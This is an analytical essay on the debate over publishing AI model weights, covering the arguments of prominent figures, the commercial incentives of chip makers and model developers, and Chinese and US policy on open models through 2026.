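Andreessen sees fear of AI as the latest "ginned-up moral panic" about a new technology, according to *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024). He thinks AI is mathematics, not a weapon, and wants big companies, startups, independent developers and open-source projects to be free to work on it. He supports open models mainly to stop a few large companies and government agencies from controlling access to the best AI.

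His firm signed the open-weights letter in July 2026, so his position doesn't seem to have changed. The version Microsoft (2026) published also makes a case about growth, saying that American leadership depends on AI spreading to every sector, not on having one frontier model.

Michael Frank of the Wilson Center, a think tank, expects most of AI's economic value to come from applications, as it did with the internet, and cheap models leave startups more money to build them. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, he mentions a founder who used open models to cut his personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing. Frank also claims that almost the whole industry apart from Anthropic supports open models and doesn't believe in the risks. His claim about the risks goes too far, because the companies that signed the July letter accepted that open weights carry real risks.

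The effective accelerationist movement (e/acc) distrusts central control of AI. The technology writer Daniel Jeffries doesn't speak for the movement, but he shares that distrust and also wants AI to advance quickly. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, he says every estimate of the chance that AI will kill us all is made up, and he considers AI a risk worth taking, like driving a car.

His case for openness is that an organisation's staff change, so nobody can guarantee it will stay trustworthy. He points to Equifax, a credit agency that leaked the personal data of about half the US population and went on handling such data. This is a good reason to doubt gatekeepers, but it doesn't show that people would be safer without them. The harm at Equifax came from private information getting out, which is also what opponents of open weights fear.

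### A variety of models, like a varied press

Yann LeCun joined the 2024 exchange to complain that some people were lobbying against open source by invoking "the fantasy of existential risk". He expects AI models to control much of the information people see. According to *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*, an article from the business school IESE, people therefore need a variety of models, just as they need a varied press. Models will have different biases, so no single company's bias would dominate. LeCun has also argued that the free exchange of research, code and trained models keeps the United States ahead.

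LeCun's comparison with the press doesn't depend on views about extinction. Someone who expected superintelligent AI to be very dangerous could still object to one company filtering the world's news. The comparison also supports variety more than open weights, since several closed developers could offer different models. But open weights do let people change a model's biases, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. LeCun made these arguments before he left Meta, which published its main models at the time.

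### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish more carefully between risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could help show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

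They take misuse more seriously but don't think developers can prevent most of it by controlling the model. When a model writes a persuasive email, it has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a criminal trying to steal passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the attack whichever model wrote the message. To prevent biological misuse, they would rely on checks on purchases of dangerous materials. If these defences work, publishing a model's weights does less harm, because society doesn't rely on the developer's safeguards.

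Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can get powerful AI. They fear that nonproliferation would leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. Computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many people similarly depended on Windows.

They are unusually clear about what would change their minds. They sort resilience measures into four groups and expect three of them to help however AI develops. The fourth, which includes open releases and more competition, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing the measures in this group cautiously and being ready to change course. Their beliefs about risk therefore affect their view of openness, and someone who accepted the rest of their reasoning but expected superintelligence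 soon might prefer closed models.

In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson agrees with them that AI will change the economy slowly but thinks its dangers justify restrictions on what companies can release. They accept that attackers, unlike large organisations, can adopt AI quickly, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. But they think the priority should be to strengthen defences, because open models are only months behind closed ones.

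Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also argues against nonproliferation. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she criticises open-source advocates who only argue that restrictions would fail, because that does nothing about the danger. She suggests treating the lag between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. That is a reason to accept open models eventually, but also a reason not to publish a frontier model on its first day, which would leave no time to prepare.

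### Why Jeremy Howard fears safety rules

In May 2023 Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, joined Narayanan and the philosopher Seth Lazar in responding to the statement on extinction. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), they argued that other AI risks were as important and more urgent. They thought the greatest danger came from people using technology to gain power and wealth.

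Howard developed the point about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023). He was responding to proposals for governments to set safety standards for frontier models and perhaps license their developers. If AI progress stalls, he wrote, such rules would be unnecessary but tolerable. He worried more about their effects if AI became the most powerful technology in history.

Howard reasons that a model is a general-purpose tool, so nobody can guarantee that people will use it safely. A rule that demands a guarantee would leave the public with a restricted service, while company insiders kept the full model. The insiders' advantage would grow as AI became more powerful, especially if they could use the model to build better ones. Criminals and governments would try to steal the weights, and ambitious people would try to get jobs at the companies or the licensing agency.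 He thinks this imbalance of power could destroy society.

He would regulate how people use AI instead. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection, and some uses would need safety checks first. If criminals could make a pathogen with a desktop DNA printer, he would secure the printers rather than restrict the world's computers.

Howard argued that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The distinction between developing and using a model has become harder to maintain. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test, so a developer can cause harm without releasing anything. Howard could reply that testing is a kind of use, but then his rules would have to apply inside the labs. He also assumes that wide access will help defenders at least as much as attackers, which is doubtful in biology.

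Howard's expectations about AI seem to have changed more than his view of openness. In December 2023, in remarks that Willison quotes, he said that language models were not a path to superintelligence and cited their failures at simple planning puzzles. Models have since become much better at such problems. By June 2026 he was discussing AI that improves itself as a practical matter, but he still wanted to "open it up and democratize it". He also said that a leading lab that really wanted to slow down should let everyone except itself use its best model for frontier research. It makes sense that he still favors openness, because his 2023 argument for it becomes stronger as AI becomes more powerful.

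### Khosla's case for speed without openness

Khosla said in December 2023 that sentient AI was about as likely as an asteroid to kill everyone. He considered China a danger "orders of magnitude" greater, according to *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk* (Robison, 2023). He thinks whoever wins the AI race will win the economic race, and worries that China could use AI bots to sway individual voters.

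Khosla accepts that openness speeds up research. In a post that IESE quotes, he wrote that anyone who wanted the fastest possible progress should share their work with as many people as possible. But he thought this approach was right for basic science, not for something like the Manhattan Project. So he accepts one of the accelerationists' main arguments for openness but rejects their conclusion, because publication would speed up China too. He objects only to opening the most advanced models. He called himself a big fan of open source in almost every other area in a television interview, which CEOInterviews transcribed in *Vinod Khosla on AI competition with China*.

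Khosla was still comparing open-source AI with the Manhattan Project in December 2024 (Joaquin, 2024, *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*), and Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026 that he remained concerned about China's progress. He was also an early investor in OpenAI, which gives him a financial interest in closed models.

Andreessen replied in 2024 that if AI were like the atomic bomb, the labs would need armed guards and strict vetting. He said their security was so poor that he assumed China was downloading all their research every night. Khosla agreed that the labs needed better security and wanted the government to help.

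Khosla's argument also requires the United States to have a lead that secrecy can protect. If China is only months behind, keeping American models closed denies it much less than if it were several years behind. The R Street Institute, in *Model Panic*, draws the opposite conclusion from competition with China. It argues that restricting open models gives ground to China, and may make a capability harder for some people to get without preventing them from getting it. Someone who strongly wants to beat China may therefore support or oppose open models, depending on whether they think wide use or secrecy does more for American strength.

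### Aschenbrenner's locked-down programme

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the comparison with the Manhattan Project further than Khosla did. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, and that the leading labs would more or less voluntarily merge.

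He wanted America to build AI quickly, but in another chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he warned of "very real safety risks", including that people can't yet fully control the systems they are building. He thought people could manage these risks if they took them seriously enough. He rejected an indefinite pause, but also accused effective accelerationists of denying the risks by assuming that AI would never be more than clever chatbots.

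He objected that if everything were published, China could take a superintelligence built in America, run it on more computers with less caution, and take over the world. He also thought terrorist groups and hostile states would get the means to make terrible new weapons. But he expected open models a couple of years behind the frontier to play an important role in spreading the benefits of AI.

Loss of control was part of his case for secrecy. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that a lead of one or two years might allow an extra six months of safety research at a critical moment, whereas developers with a lead of one or two months would feel they had to race ahead. He proposed isolated data centres, security clearances and constant monitoring of staff, and accepted that these measures might slow research by 10%. He thought slower progress that the country kept to itself was better than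 faster progress that China could steal at once.

In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner quotes Andreessen's description of the labs' poor security. Andreessen was taking Khosla's comparison to what he considered an absurd conclusion, whereas Aschenbrenner took the problem literally and wanted to fix it. They agreed that the labs were easy to steal from, but disagreed about whether AI was something a government should guard.

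Aschenbrenner expected American labs to get years ahead if they protected their secrets, and open models to fall further behind. Open models are now only months behind. This counts against his forecast but doesn't refute it, because he also predicted that poor security would let China keep up.

His plan also requires a lot of trust in the American government. He argued that courts, elections and a military chain of command have restrained people with power for centuries, while the special governance structures at AI labs failed their first test. Buterin fears this kind of central control. A reply on the blog Continuations takes the prospect of superintelligence just as seriously, but calls for several superintelligences developed in the open.

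Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund based on his forecasts, and the fund had grown to $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into* (Goldman, 2025). This suggests he still believed in rapid progress, but we can infer little from it about his current view of open models.

### Does doubting catastrophe make openness the natural choice?

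Someone who doubts catastrophe has one less reason to keep models closed, but they may have other reasons, and they don't automatically have a reason to publish. The people discussed here reach their views on openness by combining their beliefs about risk with a further belief.

| Person | Risk belief | View on the most capable models | What connects the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | AI will not turn on humanity | Developers should be free to publish | Competition is better than control by a few companies or officials |
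| LeCun | Extinction is a fantasy | Open | People need a variety of models |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Loss of control is speculative, but misuse is real | Open, with caution | Defences outside the model work better |
| Howard | Concentrated power is the greater danger | Open | Restrictions give insiders too much power |
| Khosla | Extinction is about as likely as an asteroid strike | Closed | Publishing helps China |
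| Aschenbrenner | Loss of control is serious but manageable | Closed until they are a couple of years old | A secure American lead buys time for safety |

Beliefs about property can also lead people who don't fear catastrophe to oppose open models. Dean Ball of OpenAI warned that a world dominated by open weights could mean "full AI communism", Scientific American reported. Ball signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so he isn't a clear example of someone who doesn't fear catastrophe, but his objection could appeal to many people who don't. One concern is that companies won't pay to develop frontier models if others give away something similar.

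*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) replies that free alternatives pose little threat if customers will still pay for frontier models, and that customers switching to them would be ordinary competition. It argues that Ball can't consistently claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will destroy investment in it.

But both claims could be true if open models catch up quickly. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month, after running costs, until a free model matches it. If that takes eight months, the developer earns $1.6 billion and can afford to train another. If it takes four months, the developer earns $800 million and doesn't recover the training cost, even though customers valued the model highly. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how someone could oppose open frontier models for economic reasons alone.

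Doubting catastrophe more strongly supports a narrower conclusion, that governments shouldn't ban open models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Anyone who agrees, and considers catastrophe unlikely, has good reason to oppose a ban intended to prevent one. But the same principle also leaves companies free to keep their weights private. So someone who doubts catastrophe and has no strong views about China, corporate power or property might oppose a ban without minding whether any particular company publishes its models.

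## How much of the disagreement do commercial interests explain?

Commercial interests explain a good deal about which models companies publish, but less about which letters they sign. During the July 2026 dispute, Axios observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic, both then preparing to go public, earn their money from models that only they control. But some companies took positions that don't fit their business, and many people in the debate have no model to sell.

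### Why free models help companies that sell something else

Economists call two goods complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. AI models need chips to run, so models and chips are complements.

Suppose 1,000 businesses are considering an AI system, and the most that each would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100 a month. Each needs a model, which costs $40, and computing, which costs $30. The chip maker spends $10 to supply that computing. At a total price of $70, 300 businesses buy the system. Then someone publishes an equally good model for free. These numbers are invented:

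| Per month | Model costs $40 | Model is free |
|---|---|---|
| Total price to each business | $70 | $30 |
| Businesses that buy | 300 | 700 |
| Chip maker's profit | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| Model developer's revenue | $12,000 | $0 |

The free model is worth $8,000 a month to the chip maker, which could sensibly spend up to that much to train and publish one itself. Nvidia publishes models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights and came out in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Free models also lower costs for companies that build applications on other people's models. The president of the coding company Replit told Forlini that everyone in the industry would welcome price pressure from Chinese models.

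At these prices, a company that sells both the model and the computing earns $18,000 a month if it charges for the model and $14,000 if it gives the model away, so it should keep the model closed. But if a rival has already published an equally good model, the company can no longer earn the $12,000 from its model and loses nothing by publishing it.

Real releases fit this pattern. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared major language models with the best open model available when each came out. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish a model if it led by 10 points on a 100-point benchmark. That could reflect caution as well as profit, since a model far ahead of the open ones also adds the most marginal risk. Caution is a weaker explanation for the paper's other main finding, that big technology companies, which have many products to put a model into, were about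 20% more likely to publish than other for-profit developers with similar models.

Nvidia's shares fell 17% after DeepSeek published its free R1 model in January 2025, the opposite of what we would expect if free models help chip makers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) attributes the fall to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained the model very cheaply, which made investors doubt that developers would need so many chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue then rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in a year, so cheaper AI doesn't seem to have reduced demand for its chips.

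Kimi K3 cost much more to use than R1 had, and investors reacted differently. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6%, but those of the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which depend heavily on their models, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish models but have large businesses to use them in, barely moved. Taboga warns that company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and the war with Iran affected prices in the same few days. Still, the pattern suggests that a new open model hurts companies that sell little besides models, even if they publish their own weights.

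The loss to closed developers is also smaller than in the invented example, because customers pay for a reliable service, tools that work with the model, and a supplier they can hold to a contract, as well as for the model itself. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch models, the closed models of the four leading American labs fell from 64% of traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, but their total use rose nearly fortyfold.

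### The first 25 signatories

The 25 organisations on the first list that Nvidia published, on 24 July, are a small enough sample to sort by main business:

| Main business | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 2 | Nvidia, Dell |
| Cloud and hosting | 3 | Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face |
| Applications and other users of AI | 9 | Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Meta, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
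| Open models | 4 | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Reflection |
| Closed models | 0 | None |
| Investment | 3 | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
| Nonprofits, trade groups and model testing | 4 | American Innovators Network, Arena, Linux Foundation, Mozilla |

Fourteen of the 25 signatories sell products used with models or built on them, and another four develop open models themselves. Some of these classifications are debatable. Meta is counted as an application company because it earns nearly all its money from advertising, but it also develops models. Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta was then offering Muse Spark only through its own apps and service. It is also hard to say what the investors stood to gain. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has invested in both Mistral and OpenAI.

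The zero for closed models is weak evidence, because only a handful of companies mainly sell frontier models that nobody can download, and 25 technology companies picked at random would probably include none of them. The main American sellers of closed models, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceX, are a better test. Their business would suggest that all four would stay off the list. All four were missing on Friday, but by Monday only Anthropic was.

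The later list of 273 names, published by Nvidia and its co-signatories, includes many more sellers of complements, such as the chip makers AMD and Intel and the cloud company CoreWeave. It also includes Uber, Spotify and DoorDash, which mostly stand to gain as customers.

### Google, Amazon and OpenAI

Google sells access to its Gemini models, but it also rents out computers, designs its own AI chips and publishes small open models called Gemma. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so free models could reduce the value of those stakes, but its cloud business can charge for running any model. When OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google offered it to their cloud customers within days, according to AWSInsider (2025).

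Amazon published its own large model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) explained that customers had asked for models they could run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data. Ergo solved 65.4% of the tasks on Amazon's internal software engineering test, compared with 85.3% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, so Amazon probably couldn't have charged the price of a frontier model for it. Amazon can still earn money by selling the computing power to run Ergo. Anyone may run the model elsewhere, but Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that its fastest version produces 2,200 tokens a second on Amazon's own chips, compared with just over 400 for the standard service.

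These explanations are plausible but a little too easy to come up with. Google's cloud business could explain why it signed the letter, but its income from Gemini could have explained a refusal. When a company has several businesses, commercial interest is informative only if someone works out beforehand which business matters most.

OpenAI has less to gain from other people's open models. Forlini suggests the company may have been more worried about officials deciding which models companies can offer. It had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the same month officials forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. OpenAI could therefore have had a commercial reason to oppose a ban on its competitors' models.

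OpenAI had already urged the government to require security tests for new models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in CTech's *The battle over open AI models intensifies*. Signing the letter also left it free to keep doing so. A letter that asked companies to publish their best models would have been a better test of their interests.

### OpenAI's changes of position

A company's changes over time can be better evidence of commercial influence than signatures on public statements. If a company changes how openly it releases its models when its business changes, but its leaders' stated view of the danger stays the same, the business is the more likely cause.

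When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, it promised that it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. But within weeks Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. OpenAI released the emails in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk, so it had a reason to choose emails that supported its side. Still, they show that long before OpenAI had anything to sell, some of its leaders expected it to share less.

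OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released progressively larger versions, then the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no commercial model to protect, so this is one of the better examples of a developer withholding a model out of fear of misuse rather than commercial interest.

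The reasons for keeping GPT-3 closed in 2020 were more mixed. By then OpenAI had a for-profit arm and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. It said that selling access would pay for research, that few organisations could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off people who misused the service. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept even the model's size secret, citing both competition and safety.

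In January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek published R1, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August. EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models* describes them as a move to compete with Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Two days after the gpt-oss release, OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept closed.

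Altman had signed the statement on extinction in 2023 and hadn't withdrawn his support, so competition seems a better explanation for OpenAI's shift toward open weights than a new view of the danger. But fear of misuse still affected the release, since OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for safety tests.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might become less open and then more open again for purely commercial reasons. In its mathematical model, a developer chooses a price and a degree of openness, and another company builds an application on the developer's AI. Openness makes the application easier to build, but it also helps that company switch to a competitor's AI later. But the company also learns to get good results from the first developer's AI, which gives it a reason to stay.

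If this learning is worth little, the developer does best by being fully open, charging a high price and accepting that the customer will leave. If it is worth more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. If it is worth a great deal, the customer's experience makes leaving unattractive, so the developer can cut its price and become more open again. Openness here includes documentation and tools as well as weights, and the result holds only under certain conditions. But the result doesn't depend on beliefs about danger, so a reversal like OpenAI's doesn't by itself show that anyone changed their mind about risk.

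### Meta's return to open models

In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg openly gave Meta's commercial reasons for publishing Llama. He pointed out that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away didn't undercut its revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed system, as Meta's apps depended on Apple's. Beyond these commercial reasons, he argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) similarly describes a leading model as the business goal for OpenAI but a tool for other goals at Meta.

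Zuckerberg was more cautious in a July 2025 letter about superintelligence than he had been a year earlier. He stressed safety and suggested that Meta would be careful about what it made open source, as Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter* reported. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, mainly for use in its own products.

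In August, Meta published a family of small models called Muse Glimmer and promised to open a version of Muse Spark. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Muse Spark Open came out on 15 October with 816 billion weights. Its licence lets many developers use it for free but limits some commercial use. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, citing security and performance.

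Zuckerberg's account of the danger changed too. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that by August 2026 he considered the biggest risk to be one entity having too much control. His views are compatible, and he could have believed all along that openness improves safety, that superintelligence calls for care and that concentrated power is dangerous. But each time, he emphasised the view that suited what Meta was doing. A chief executive's statements about risk are therefore weak evidence of why the company publishes a model or keeps it closed.

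Zuckerberg has also promised that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models meet them. If the board ever stops a release that Meta badly wants, that will be much better evidence that safety concerns affect the company's decisions.

### Elon Musk, from the pause letter to Grok

Musk's stated fear of AI has changed less than his business interests. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI. Critics suspected he wanted time to catch up. xAI launched its chatbot, Grok, that November as a paid feature of his social network, X, and kept the weights private.

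At the end of February 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. Less than three weeks later, his company xAI published the weights of Grok-1, even though that same month he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% to 20%.

xAI gave up little by publishing Grok-1, because the model was well behind the best ones, and the release made Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI look more principled. But Musk had helped found OpenAI partly because he feared that Google would control AI, so his dislike of concentrated power is older than xAI. He also supported SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on his own company. Commercial interest helps explain when he published Grok-1, but it doesn't explain his support for the bill well.

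### Is Anthropic protecting its business?

The investor Bill Gurley thinks Anthropic did not sign the letter because open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy", The Next Web reported. Amodei replies that he opposes a ban on Chinese open models even though it would protect companies like his. In his post for Anthropic, he also wrote that he had held the same concerns for many years.

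This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants a ban, but a weaker one to the broader charge of self-interest, because all three policies he does support could help the company. Chip controls slow down Chinese competitors. Action against large-scale distillation makes it harder for them to copy Claude. Mandatory tests would take Anthropic time and might block its own releases, and less capable models would be exempt. But a large closed developer can afford tests more easily than a small open one.

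Beliefs about openness may also shape commercial interests. Someone who already thinks it is dangerous to publish powerful models, but still wants to build them, will probably start a company that sells access. Amodei helped create GPT-2 at OpenAI, which withheld the full model in 2019, about two years before he co-founded Anthropic. That fits his claim to have been consistent, although it doesn't show how much say he had in the decision to withhold the model.

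A policy can also be both self-serving and right. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced capabilities. On the other side, Nvidia would sell more chips if open models spread, but that is not evidence for or against the claim that these models help defenders more than attackers.

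### People with no model to sell

Academics and nonprofits can have interests even if they don't sell anything. Artzi, a Cornell professor, calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. He also discloses that he works for Google DeepMind, and he deliberately leaves Google out of his argument. Nonprofits such as EleutherAI need model weights to do their work, and the Linux Foundation looks after the licence that Nvidia used for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

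But the need for research access can't explain why academics disagree. Yoshua Bengio and Fei-Fei Li both built their careers in university research, but they took opposite sides on SB 1047. Income from AI also can't explain much of the split among voters in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, since very few of them could have had a model to sell.

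## Why do governments promote open models, and when do they restrict them?

Governments, like companies, tend to promote open models when they gain more from wide use than from exclusive control. A country behind the leader can win users and influence abroad if its companies give their models away. A country with no leading developer can run other people's open models without a foreign company's permission. The leading country has more to lose, because its rivals can use anything its companies publish.

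### What leaders and followers stand to gain

Suppose a country's best closed model is 12 months ahead of anything its rivals can build or download. If the developer publishes the weights, the rivals gain a year of progress. But if one rival has already published a model that is only four months behind, publishing the weights gives away four months at most. Keeping them secret also has a drawback by then, because programmers around the world are building products on the rival's model and getting used to its tools.

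The United States leads in closed models, so it has a reason to protect them, but most of the strongest open models are Chinese. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Chinese developers were clearly behind in early 2025 and had little to lose by publishing their models. Now that their models are close to the frontier, the Chinese government has more reason to restrict their release.

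### China's support for open source and its limits

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) called it his most in-depth discussion of AI so far. Xi urged countries to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open source" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He then said that AI must be secure and "always under human control", which he thought would require new laws, monitoring and emergency systems.

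In *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order*, Semafor (2026) reported a speech by Xi as a vow to challenge American dominance with open-source models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks this reading leaves out half of what Xi said. Xi's phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates large language models, and Chinese officials routinely pair development with security. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

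China has gained a lot from open releases. Webster points out that these releases put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, create goodwill, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also suit developers short of chips, because users who run a model on their own hardware don't use the developer's chips. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says China has a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries dependent on its AI because the United States has no cheap open alternative.

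Chinese leaders have also become more vocal about the dangers. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that the speech contained Xi's first known AI-specific warning about loss of control. But she isn't sure he means what AI safety researchers mean by the phrase, because Chinese officials also use "control" for political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks officials paid less attention to the safety of the models themselves while Chinese developers lagged. If Lu is right, a country's position in the AI race affects its stated view of the risk as well as its policy on openness.

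Signs of tighter rules had appeared before the speech. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the commerce ministry had discussed limits on the most advanced models, both open and closed, in meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technologies would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or within China. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post, expected that Beijing might come to consider models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos too dangerous to publish.

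The rules that followed were milder. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models, agents and computing clusters (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. The ministry took comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering relevant exports immediately.

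A ministry spokesperson explained the draft to the state news agency Xinhua, as Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. It would treat the ways of taking a model abroad differently:

| How a foreign user gets a restricted Chinese model | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or programming service | Not covered |
| On servers abroad that the Chinese company controls | Covered, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
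| Installed on other servers abroad | Covered |
| By downloading newly published weights | Covered, but gets an automatic licence |

The last row is surprising because publishing the weights, which transfers the technology to everyone, would be easier than installing the same model for one foreign customer. We would expect the reverse if the ministry mainly worried about foreigners getting or misusing the technology. The spokesperson said the government wanted to support an open-source ecosystem, so for now it seems to consider the benefits of openness greater than these risks.

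The draft is stricter about hacking. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. General-purpose models are the difficult case, because a model that is good at programming can do both. The spokesperson's explanation doesn't cover them.

Companies have so far been able to carry on. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account's assurance that companies could continue commercialising their models as usual. But the ministry also learns about planned releases in advance through registration, so it could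 more easily stop one later.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown. The best models need expensive hardware, and anyone using one to organise opposition would still have to communicate through platforms the state watches closely. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger.

### The United States, from monitoring to promotion

In his October 2023 order on AI, President Biden asked the government to study open-weight models. In response, the NTIA held a consultation and published a report in July 2024. It assessed marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to restrict future models if those signs appeared.

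In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not open ones. It also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open model. This second exemption makes sense if marginal risk is what matters, but it meant a Chinese developer could have loosened American controls by publishing a stronger open model. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was scrapping the rule.

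America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, went further than the NTIA by encouraging open models. It said open models could become global standards in business and research, and aimed to make those standards American. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models, and proposed helping startups and academics get computing power. Although it promoted openness, it also called for the government to test frontier models for cyber and biological risks.

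The Biden and Trump administrations talked about AI risk very differently, but neither restricted American open weights. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

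### What Washington decided about Chinese models in 2026

After the arguments of July 2026, Washington restricted Chinese developers' access to chips but left American businesses free to use Chinese models. One proposal was to put more Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist of organisations to which American companies can't export certain goods without a licence. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of officials had approved listing DeepSeek but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the administration had still not blacklisted any developer over distillation.

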